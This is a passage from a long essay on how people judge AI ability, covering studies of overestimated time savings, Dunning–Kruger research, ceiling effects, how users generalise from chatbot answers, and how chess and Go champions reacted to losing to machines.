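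Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar imbalance in how people judge time. People predicted their own speed accurately but greatly overestimated how much time AI would save. The three studies involved 2,691 people and small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. People expected to take 99 seconds per task on their own, and those who worked alone took 94. They expected to take 43 seconds with AI, but those who used it took 86. They did not overrate all help to this degree, since they expected another participant's help to save only a little time.

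On the easier jobs, such as adding 27 and 56, using AI made people about ten seconds slower, largely because typing a request and reading the reply takes time. They had overestimated the convenience of a chatbot, without doubting that they could do the jobs themselves. People whom Yu and colleagues had assigned to use AI for two jobs were more convinced afterwards that it saved time than people who had worked alone. They also chose it more often for the next jobs, 44.5 percent of the time against 27.7 percent.

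### Smarter than whom, and at what?

In the experiments that measured both people and AI, people placed themselves too far below the AI. The clearest sign of the opposite error is in YouGov's July 2026 poll, where 28 percent said that AI was worse than people at questions requiring complex reasoning. The law school problems require such reasoning, and a 2024 version of ChatGPT had already beaten the average unaided person on them by about four problems in twenty. Those respondents therefore ranked people too high on at least that kind of reasoning. It is harder to judge whether the 37 percent who thought AI was less creative than people were right, because creativity can't be scored against a set of correct answers.

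These respondents were ranking people in general, but the results depend heavily on which people a pollster names. In the same poll, 52 percent said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 51 percent said so of Joe Biden. Only 23 percent said it was better than the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, while 27 percent said he was better. AI led the average person by four points, but it led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, mainly because each party's supporters had such a low opinion of the other's. A change in any of these figures could therefore reflect a change in people's opinion of the humans rather than of AI.

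Answers also depend on whether people are asked if AI is smarter than they are or if it can think. In Rainie's report, 49 percent of users called the models smarter than themselves, but only 39 percent said that their main model showed the capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. So at least one user in ten called a model smarter without saying that it could think even occasionally. These people may mean that the model knows more or answers faster, which they could believe without believing that it thinks.

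## Can people recognise an intelligence greater than their own?

About half of American chatbot users say the model they use is smarter than they are, but they may not be able to tell a slightly smarter machine from a vastly smarter one. The psychologist David Dunning argues that people struggle to make this distinction even with other people, because judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it.

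### When a better answer looks wrong

Dunning (2011) uses grammar as an example in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*. Someone who can't write a grammatical sentence will also have trouble judging whether someone else's is grammatical. He calls this a double burden, because the gaps in knowledge that lead people to make mistakes also stop them from noticing those mistakes, or from noticing when others have chosen better.

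*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) tested whether people who lack a skill can recognise it in others. Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test, and a few weeks later invited back the 17 in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each student looked at five classmates' tests and estimated how many questions each classmate had got right. The top group's estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom group. The top students were wrong by about two questions per test and the bottom students by about three and a half. After seeing the other tests, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, which made them more accurate. The bottom students still thought they had done well, even though they had seen several tests better than their own. With only 36 students, the size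 of these differences is uncertain.

In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, Dunning described a later experiment on logic. People looked at 20-question tests completed by students whose scores ranged from terrible to perfect. They correctly identified the students who had got about four questions right. But on average they thought a student with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13 right. Offering them up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference.

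People would produce both results if they marked an answer right whenever it matched their own. Suppose a judge would get 12 of the 20 questions right, and each question has five options. A perfect student agrees with her on only those 12, so she gives him 12, which is eight too low. A student with four right answers, whose other choices are random, will agree with her on about four questions. On average, they both get 2.4 questions right and pick the same wrong option on 1.6. Her mark for him is accurate only by luck. She would give 20 only to a student who shared all her mistakes. The undergraduates who took Kruger and Dunning's 20-question logic test averaged 12.9, close to the mark that Dunning's judges gave a perfect paper.

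Sometimes, though, people can recognise an answer they could not have found. Someone who has overlooked the word "knife" in a grid of letters can see it once somebody points to it. Dunning describes an experiment in which he and Deanna Caputo asked people to find words in three such grids, taken from the game Boggle. On average, people thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154. After seeing the full list they lowered their opinion of their own ability, and in a follow-up experiment they bet less money on beating another student.

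Dunning accepts that the problem varies by subject. In another interview, the University of Michigan's *Why we think we know more than we do*, he said that performing and judging are practically the same in logic but not in sport. He also recalled thinking he was a pretty good cellist until he heard a recording by Jacqueline du Pré and recognised how much better she was.

### The statistical objection

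Dunning is better known for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves most. On the 1999 logic test, students in the bottom quarter on average outscored 12 percent of their classmates but thought they had outscored 62 percent.

Critics reply that arithmetic alone can produce this pattern. Researchers usually measure overestimation by subtracting a person's score from their estimate of it, so a lower score increases the result even if the estimate stays the same. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 2,043 hospital visitors who took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter averaged around 35 percent and the top quarter around 55 percent, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. The bottom quarter therefore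 overestimated themselves by about 35 points and the top quarter by about 15, although neither group had more insight than the other. This is an example of regression to the mean. When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other.

Bad luck on the test can add to the effect, but Dunning replies that it adds little. When he and his colleagues estimated how unreliable an exam's scores were and corrected for it, the weakest students still overestimated themselves by nearly as much. He also objects that calling the pattern regression only relabels it, without explaining why people's estimates are so loosely related to their scores. His critics agree that the pattern is real. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, call it a "common finding" but disagree with Dunning about its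 cause.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested whether poor insight causes weak performers to overestimate themselves. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that involved choosing which of two shapes completed a pattern. They measured skill with 48 puzzles and overestimation with 90 different ones, so that bad luck on the first set could not make someone seem to overestimate themselves on the second. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each of the 90 puzzles. The weakest performers were less confident than the strongest, and in a statistical model their low scores accounted for almost all of their overestimation. However, they were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They were nearly as unsure when they were right as when they were wrong, while the strongest performers were much more confident when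 they were right.

Difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones would stop people from recognising a superintelligence, and both sides of the dispute accept that weaker performers have this difficulty. McIntosh and colleagues find it unsurprising, since a person who lacks the information to solve a puzzle also lacks the information to know whether she has solved it. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, repeated some of the 1999 work with about 4,000 people and also concluded that low performers are less sensitive to evidence about whether an answer is correct. A person can therefore be suitably modest about her own answer and still not know which of two other answers is better. The statistical objection also does not apply to the experiment in which students marked each other's grammar, because that result did not depend on the difference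 between students' scores and their self-assessments.

### A minute of video

People usually judge each other's intelligence from conversation. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment by Christoph Heine and colleagues. They showed 198 people, most of them university students, 50 one-minute videos of speakers who had taken intelligence tests. The speakers read out a weather report, described something they had recently enjoyed, explained the word "symmetry" or acted in a short role play. The viewers rated each speaker's intelligence on a five-point scale and took the same tests.

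More intelligent viewers judged intelligence slightly more accurately. An online discussion of the paper, *The good judge of intelligence*, gives the correlation as about 0.21. At that correlation, a viewer in the top half for intelligence would have about a 57 percent chance of being in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. With 198 viewers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.34.

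More intelligent people may be better at reading others in general, not only at judging their intelligence. Murphy and Hall (2011) combined 38 samples totalling 2,988 people and found a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and skill at reading other people's emotions and meanings. In Heine's experiment, skill at recognising emotions predicted accuracy in judging intelligence about as well as intelligence did.

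If people needed high intelligence to recognise it in others, the correlation should have been much stronger. The accurate viewers relied on how clearly the speakers spoke, what they said and the vocabulary they used. A person can notice a large vocabulary without having one. These cues may work much less well for comparing two exceptional people, since a good physicist and a great one would probably read a weather report aloud equally well.

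### The managers who were too clever

In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) asked subordinates, peers and bosses to rate 379 mid-level managers, with an average of nearly eight raters per manager. Among the 171 managers with intelligence scores, ratings of good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

Dean Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind in 1985. In his model, a leader can influence people who are less intelligent than she is, provided that they are close enough to follow what she says, which he takes to mean within one standard deviation. People who are more intelligent than she is can criticise her and weaken her influence. If intelligence in the group follows a bell curve and the leader is *z* standard deviations above the group's average, her influence depends on

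[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

where Φ(z) is the share of the group below her. The first bracket is the share who can follow her and the second is the share who can criticise her. The difference is largest when *z* is ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. At that point 31 percent of the group can follow her and 12 percent can criticise her. A leader three standard deviations above the average would have almost no critics, but only 2 percent of the group could follow her.

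IQ scales have a standard deviation of 15, so the best leader in the model scores about 18 points above her group's average. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106 and therefore predicted a peak at 124. They found a peak near 120, which was within sampling error of their prediction.

The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Antonakis and colleagues found a clear downward slope at an IQ of 128, but if the scores were, as they report, roughly normally distributed, only about ten of the 171 managers scored that high. They also predicted that ratings of bad leadership would be lowest near the same IQ, but did not find this.

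The raters judged leadership, such as whether a manager inspired people and set a strategy, and were not asked how clever he was. A team could recognise that their manager was brilliant and still mark him down because he seemed aloof or gave explanations they could not follow. Antonakis and colleagues note that historians tend to rate more intelligent American presidents higher, but that the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins. They quote an old remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The lower ratings above an IQ of 120 could mean that people missed the extra intelligence, or that they saw it and did not like working under someone who had it.

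Simonton's model also assumes that very intelligent leaders do not simplify what they say, because doing so would seem condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. If a leader can simplify without putting anyone off, the model no longer predicts a decline. A superintelligence with the social skill that Bostrom's definition includes might well manage this.

### The ceiling on what a judge can see

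The managers and the filmed speakers were all within the human range. Some invented numbers can illustrate what might happen when a judge compares two systems that are both far above her. Suppose that a system's chance of answering a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the Elo formula in different units, with a question in place of the opponent. A system has a 50 percent chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. For three imaginary systems, the formula gives:

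| | Ability 3 | Ability 6 | Ability 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions of difficulty 0 | 95% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| Questions of difficulty 4 | 27% | 88% | 99% |

Suppose that the judge can mark questions of difficulty 0 but not questions of difficulty 4. If she sets 20 easy questions, she should expect about 19 right answers from the first system and 20 from the second. She may see no difference, because the first system has a 38 percent chance of a perfect score. On 20 hard questions, the first system would get about 5 right and the second about 18, but she could not mark them. If engineers then replaced the second system with the third, the expected score on her easy questions would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, and she might reasonably conclude that progress had stopped.

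Some tests have what test designers call a ceiling effect. According to Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, a test can't distinguish very good performers from exceptional ones if both tend to get the maximum score.

A patient judge could tell which system was stronger by asking 10,000 easy questions, since the first would make about 474 mistakes and the second about 25. But she would have to mark the answers almost perfectly, and she could work out how the systems would do on hard questions only by assuming that the formula held. Real AI systems are less regular than this. One may fail a question that people find easy and answer another that they cannot, so no single number can describe its ability.

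### Ways round the ceiling

In a contest, people can judge ability by who wins. A beginner who could not evaluate Kasparov's moves can still read a tournament table, and Elo ratings can rank players far above her because they are based on those players' games against each other. This only works if the opponents are strong enough. Two chess engines that each beat every human would look equally good until they played each other. A win also doesn't show whether the winner is good at anything else, and many kinds of work have no clear winning condition like checkmate. Debate lacks one too, even though it is a contest. Dunning reports that the weakest quarter of teams in the early rounds of a college debate tournament thought they were winning nearly 60 percent of their matches, when they won 22 percent.

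People can also judge a machine by outcomes they can observe. Dunning knows that he is a horrible golfer because he can see his ball land in the poison ivy. Patients could see that they had recovered after taking a drug designed by a superintelligence, even if they didn't understand the chemistry. But they might have recovered anyway, so they would need to know what happened to similar people who did not take the drug. Many people do not see why this comparison matters. Dunning cites a 2008 survey that asked roughly 1,500 American adults whether to test a blood pressure drug by giving it to 1,000 people, or by giving it to 500 people and a placebo to another 500. Only 38 percent chose the test with a placebo group and gave a good reason. Some outcomes also take decades to appear, and if a machine prevents a disaster, there may be nothing to observe.

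A computer can check answers in mathematics and some software, even when the system that produced them is far more capable than the people reading them. The proof checker Lean can show that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was difficult or worth proving. Most people would have to ask mathematicians about that.

People who rely on trusted experts can recognise ability up to the experts' own level. In a study that Dunning describes, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92 percent of the glove mistakes that their instructors saw, but only 15 percent of the swab mistakes. A patient who listens to the instructor benefits from knowledge that neither she nor the student has. But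 to choose which experts to trust, she must again judge people who know more than she does.

Experts' ability to judge answers is also limited. The Templeton Foundation's *The overconfidence game* describes experiments in which Yuhan Han and Dunning quizzed experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident than other people on average, but this was because they got more answers right. Their expertise does not seem to have made them better at sensing when they were wrong. When a question is too hard for them, a machine's better answer may look like an error, as Move 37 did to the professional commentators in Seoul.

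## How do people infer what an AI can do from what they see?

Experts usually assess an AI system with a planned series of tests. Most other people form an opinion from whatever they happen to see, such as a search summary, a few answers from a free chatbot or a video of a chatbot making a silly mistake. Their conclusion depends on which system they saw, what they asked it, which answers they noticed and how far they generalised from those answers. Even if they judge every answer correctly, they can still be badly wrong about the capability gap.

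### Which system people have met

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, argued that people who disagree about AI are often judging different systems. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, he wrote that many people had based their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Others were paying for coding agents, which work through long programming jobs with little supervision. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy says that ChatGPT's voice mode will fumble "the dumbest questions", while OpenAI's best paid coding model can spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. He had seen viral videos in which voice mode could not work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

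Willison added that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. Asked how recent its knowledge was, it answered April 2024, which was two years out of date. He thought many people would not realise this, because it feels as though the AI you can talk to should be the smartest. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) similarly notes that people expect human-like interfaces to be better than machine-like ones at tasks that suit human intelligence. People who hear a fluent voice may therefore assume that its mistakes show the limits of AI in general.

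Karpathy based his argument on what he saw online, not on a survey, but figures on access support part of it. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or about one user in 18. Far fewer people ran coding agents. Even paying subscribers could not use every model, since Anthropic limited its most powerful one, Mythos, to a small number of trusted organisations. These figures do not show that using a better system changes people's minds, because people who already think highly of AI are more likely to pay for it.

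The half of American adults who do not use chatbots may picture something other than a chatbot when they think of AI. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About three in ten named chatbots, 8 percent robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*, 7 percent images and videos, and 3 percent search engines. When a poll asks whether AI is smarter than they are, some respondents may therefore be judging a search engine and others a fictional robot.

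Axios sorts people into three camps. Doubters see AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures, and don't use its full capabilities. Power users run agents around the clock, and Karpathy said he spent 16 hours a day giving them instructions. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. Axios does not estimate how many people are in each camp. Doubters and power users disagree about how capable AI is, but a resister may agree with a power user about that and still not welcome it. A doubter who tried a better system and was impressed could therefore join either of the other camps.

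### Which tasks they try

People who use the same system can get very different impressions of it, because it may be very strong at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Karpathy gives two reasons why recent progress has been greatest in technical work. Developers can automatically check whether a program passes its tests and train a model on the result, whereas essays and advice are much harder to score. Businesses also pay more for technical work, so AI companies put more of their staff on it.

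Most people do not ask chatbots to do technical work. Axios reports that Americans use them most often for basic information searches. A much stronger model may answer these almost the same way as an old one, so people may not notice how much the systems have improved. A programmer who has watched an agent finish several days' work in an hour may make the opposite mistake and assume that it has improved just as much at giving advice.

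*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why users run into more trouble than they might expect. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the system has reliable knowledge only at certain points. It tends to make larger errors where the gaps between those points are wider. Suppose that there are two gaps, one of length 1 and one of length 9. The average gap is 5. But a user whose task falls at random on the line has a 90 percent chance of landing in the longer gap, so the average gap that users encounter is

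0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2

A larger system has more points and so fewer wide gaps, but some remain. Users can do better if they learn which tasks the system does reliably and use it only for those.

People may also learn little about what a system can do from a single failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone shows that ability on a particular occasion. A child may fail a psychological test because she did not understand the wording of the question, and a language model may fail because of the format of the prompt. People can be too quick to read human abilities into a model's output, or can wrongly dismiss an ability because the model does not show it as a human would.

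### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and literature.

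For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. They seem to have had a rough sense of which subjects go together. For example, a program that Vafa and colleagues trained on the responses predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations about arithmetic. The program also predicted that people would revise their estimates 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer, but only 32 percent after a right one.

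People in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues generalised more freely across topics than Vafa's participants, who compared much more varied tasks, perhaps because the quiz questions all seemed to call for the same ability.

Inferring one ability from another works when judging people but can fail when judging a machine. One model in the study, Llama-2, correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after some swaps in a football team, then got Alice's position wrong in an almost identical problem. It also answered an economics question that involved a calculation but failed at basic arithmetic. People who saw the right answers became more confident that it would get the other questions right.

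Because of mistakes like these, a more capable system can be less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who tests the first model may decide to use it only for arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. Someone who tests the second may assume it is good at all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and a third of its answers will be wrong.

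They then compared eight real models, using their program's predictions in place of people's beliefs. GPT-4, the most capable, matched expectations best for users who would rely on a model if they were at least 50 percent sure of its answer, but worst for users who needed to be 99 percent sure. Scores at the 99 percent level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so this is weak evidence that better models mislead cautious people more.

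### What a silly mistake costs

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren and measured the difficulty of each by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly. Unlike any human test-taker, it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty.

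They then asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. For every ten-point rise in difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People expected ChatGPT to be better at mathematics than a person, but still to make more mistakes on the questions that people find harder. As a result, they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

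This assumption makes an easy mistake look worse than it is. Suppose that a woman thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. She expects a strong system to fail 1 percent of easy questions and a weak one to fail 20 percent. For hard questions, she expects 50 percent and 80 percent. If she sees the chatbot fail an easy question, she should conclude that the chance it is strong has fallen from 50 percent to

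0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5 percent

If it fails a hard question, the chance falls only to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.80), or about 38 percent. This would be sensible reasoning about a schoolchild. But suppose that strong chatbots fail 20 percent of questions and weak ones 40 percent, regardless of how hard people find them. Either failure should then lower her estimate to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or about 33 percent. After the easy mistake, her confidence falls by 45 percentage points when it should fall by 17.

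The effect in the experiment was much smaller. Some participants saw ChatGPT fail an easy question, which on average 9 percent of people got wrong, and others saw it fail a hard one, which 77 percent got wrong. Expectations fell about five percentage points more after the easy question than after the hard one (0.076 points for each point of difference in difficulty). Both failures should have had the same effect, because how hard a question was for people did not predict ChatGPT's performance.

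Difficulty mattered more after a success than after a failure. By the same calculation, people raised their expectations by about 13 points more after ChatGPT solved a hard question than after an easy one. Success at something people find very hard may therefore raise their expectations of a machine more than a silly mistake lowers them. This could lead people to overestimate a system that excels in only one field.

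Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dewey was usually right but sometimes misunderstood a question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install it and advice about baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real errors that other parents had rated equally useless. Those who saw the stranger errors lowered their opinion of Dewey's performance by 80 percent more than those who saw the more understandable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39 percent of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the second.

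Newer systems make fewer mistakes on school mathematics than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but people's habit of judging a machine by what humans find difficult does not depend on the system. If a superintelligence made a mistake that no child would make, many people would probably conclude that it was not very intelligent.

### Longer answers, more confidence

When people can't tell whether an answer is right, they may judge it by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants didn't know the subjects well, so they had to rely mainly on the explanations.

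When participants saw the models' normal explanations, they overestimated how likely the models' answers to multiple-choice questions were to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half of these right. People might have been less overconfident about a more typical set of questions.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to attribute to the choice of questions. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they rated the right one higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

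Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. The longest were typically about 60 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at picking out the correct ones. They did so 54 percent of the time with the longest explanations and 57 percent with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance. A company could therefore make its chatbot seem more capable just by having it write longer explanations.

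People were also much less confident in the model's answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When this wording matched the model's internal probabilities, people's confidence followed its accuracy more closely, and they became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They did not answer more questions correctly, probably because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the correct one. Explanations may help more if they show how the model's reasoning differs from the person's own. Koch describes research by von Zahn and colleagues in which such explanations helped people judge when to hand over a task.

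Style can also make people doubt a correct answer. *CRiDiT* (2026) tracked people's trust in AI during financial and legal tasks and found that structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable an answer seemed, even when its content was correct. One participant trusted the system less because it used the wrong legal terms, though they accepted that the translation might be to blame.

### Whether practice corrects these mistakes

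Under good conditions, regular users partly learn what a system can do. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 mathematics questions, one at a time, to either a person or an AI. After each choice, participants saw whether it had succeeded. Humans answered 78 percent of the easy questions and 23 percent of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66 percent of both correctly. The best strategy was therefore to give the AI only the hard questions.

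At the end, participants chose who should answer ten more questions of each kind. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent chose the best strategy and 34 percent gave the AI all 20 questions. When the researchers described it as a "black box", 73 percent chose the best strategy and 15 percent gave it all 20. Giving the AI every question would lower the score only slightly, from about 14.4 right answers to 13.2. These results come from only 117 people. In an earlier, larger group, people were also less likely to give the AI every question when it was described as a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best strategy, apparently because many had not realised which questions people found harder.

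Few people get such clear feedback at work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, argue from earlier research that repeated use will not fully correct people's beliefs, though they did not test this themselves. They cite an experiment in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 percent faster. The developers took 19 percent longer with the tools, but afterwards still believed they had saved time. Yu and colleagues found a similar mistake among people doing much smaller tasks.

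Qi and Wang give several reasons why people do not learn. A model's performance varies so much between tasks that its success at one is a poor guide to how it will do on another. Companies also release new models every few months, so what people learn soon goes out of date. Some people discount the evidence altogether. Patients, for example, may believe their case is too unusual for a machine to understand, however well it does with others.

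People also miss much of the evidence. A doctor who overrules an AI's diagnosis often never finds out whether it was right, so she can go on doubting a system that is better than she is. People who trust a system too much may miss its mistakes because they have stopped looking for them.

Qi and Wang's mathematical model shows how costly too much trust can be. Suppose that each project takes a worker an hour to set up, and that she can then spend time checking and correcting the AI's work. The AI would get 29 percent of projects right by itself, but she thinks it would get 50 percent right. If *t* is the number of hours she spends checking each project, its chance of success is

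1 − 0.71 × e^(−t)

She overestimates the AI, so she decides that checking is not worth her time. In 100 hours she sets up 100 projects, and 29 succeed. If she had known how good the AI was, she would have spent about 37 minutes checking each project, and about 38 would have succeeded. Without the AI, about 32 would have succeeded.

She expected 50 successes, so she would discover her mistake if someone told her which projects failed. A doubter who gave up on ChatGPT after one bad session in 2025 has no results to look at, and may still be judging AI by that session.

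## How do people react when a machine passes them at something they value?

Top chess and Go players have lost to machines in public. Their reactions are the best available record of how people react when a machine overtakes them at a skill they have spent their lives on.

### Kasparov suspects a human

In May 1997, Kasparov lost a six-game match to Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. He won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that strengthened its control of the position, which chess programs of the time rarely did. Kasparov lost that game and suggested that a strong human player had intervened. He demanded the machine's records. IBM denied cheating and turned down a rematch. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov wrote that he no longer believed IBM had cheated.

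Kasparov recognised that the move was good but thought a machine could not have found it, so he credited a person, which let him keep his low opinion of the machine. He had some reason for suspicion, since IBM had grandmasters on its team and did not share its records during the match.

Kasparov had made the opposite mistake a day earlier. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue made a pointless rook move, and Kasparov and his team concluded that it must have calculated twenty or more moves ahead and found that every other move lost. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made the program choose a move at random.

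*AI and the long game* reports that chess and Go have both become more popular since machines surpassed the best human players, and that Kasparov, after losing to a machine, went on to promote tournaments in which people and computers play as partners. A game can therefore thrive when everyone knows that the best player is a machine. The growth does not show that people liked being beaten, however, because online play would probably have brought in new players anyway.

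### Lee Sedol's world collapses

In *8 years later*, an essay for Google, Lee Sedol recalls expecting to beat AlphaGo easily and seeing the match as a casual experiment. Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* describes a memoir in which he says that the AlphaGo games he had studied, played five months earlier, looked no better than an amateur's. About ten moves into the first game, he sensed that the program had changed.

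Move 37 of the second game changed Lee Sedol's opinion of AlphaGo. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply to the move. He had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but after seeing it he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." One of the DeepMind engineers, who was thinking of the code rather than the play, disagreed. He said that to the people who had built it, AlphaGo was obviously just a computer program, and a very simple one.

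After the match, Lee said AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he must study Go more. But he retired three years later, convinced that people could no longer compete with computers. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he attributed his one win to luck and said AlphaGo had influenced his decision to retire. In a New York Times interview reprinted in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said losing had in a sense meant "my entire world was collapsing".

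The bleakest of these remarks came eight years after the match, so later events may have influenced them. In The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, Lee says that AlphaGo had none of the rhythm of a human opponent and played so well that he felt alienated. He compares learning Go from an AI to looking at the answer sheet. A player who feels this way may accept the machine's ability, but beyond any wounded pride, he has lost some of his reason for playing.

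### Players who carried on

Other professionals kept playing and improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, to score each one. If KataGo's own choice would win 55 percent of games from a position and the player's move would win 52 percent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

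The scores had barely risen in 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's win over Lee and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. New moves had once scored 0.61 points lower on average than familiar ones. In the later period, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09.

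Players seem to have done more than memorise the machine's moves. They seem to have learned something they could apply to positions they had never seen, much as the four grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess puzzles. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues removed these, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

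These records include only people who stayed in professional Go, so anyone who quit in despair drops out of them. The benefits were also uneven. Lee said in July 2026 that the strongest players had made the best use of AI and pulled further ahead of the rest, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), a Korean newspaper report.

That same month, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, meaning he began with two extra stones on the board. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, this put him about 18 points ahead and gave him a 99 percent chance of winning, presumably if he then played as well as the machine. Most people in Korean Go still expected him to lose the match and thought winning even one game would be a success. He lost the first game and won the other two.

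Players also treat a machine's moves differently from a person's. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper, explains that when a human opponent starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, it may be a mistake, but when KataGo does so, the player can be almost sure that it has calculated the consequences. Strong players therefore avoid fights with it and try to keep the lead their handicap gives them. This is a change from 2016, when commentators suspected that a strange move by AlphaGo was an error.

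Much of the press celebrated the result. The headline of 권 (2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, presented it as a sign of hope for "human intelligence". PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* left the handicap out of its headline and added that "we've still got some fight left in us". Someone who read only that headline would think that people had caught up with the machines, but the handicap was used because people had fallen so far behind.

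### Whatever machines haven't done yet

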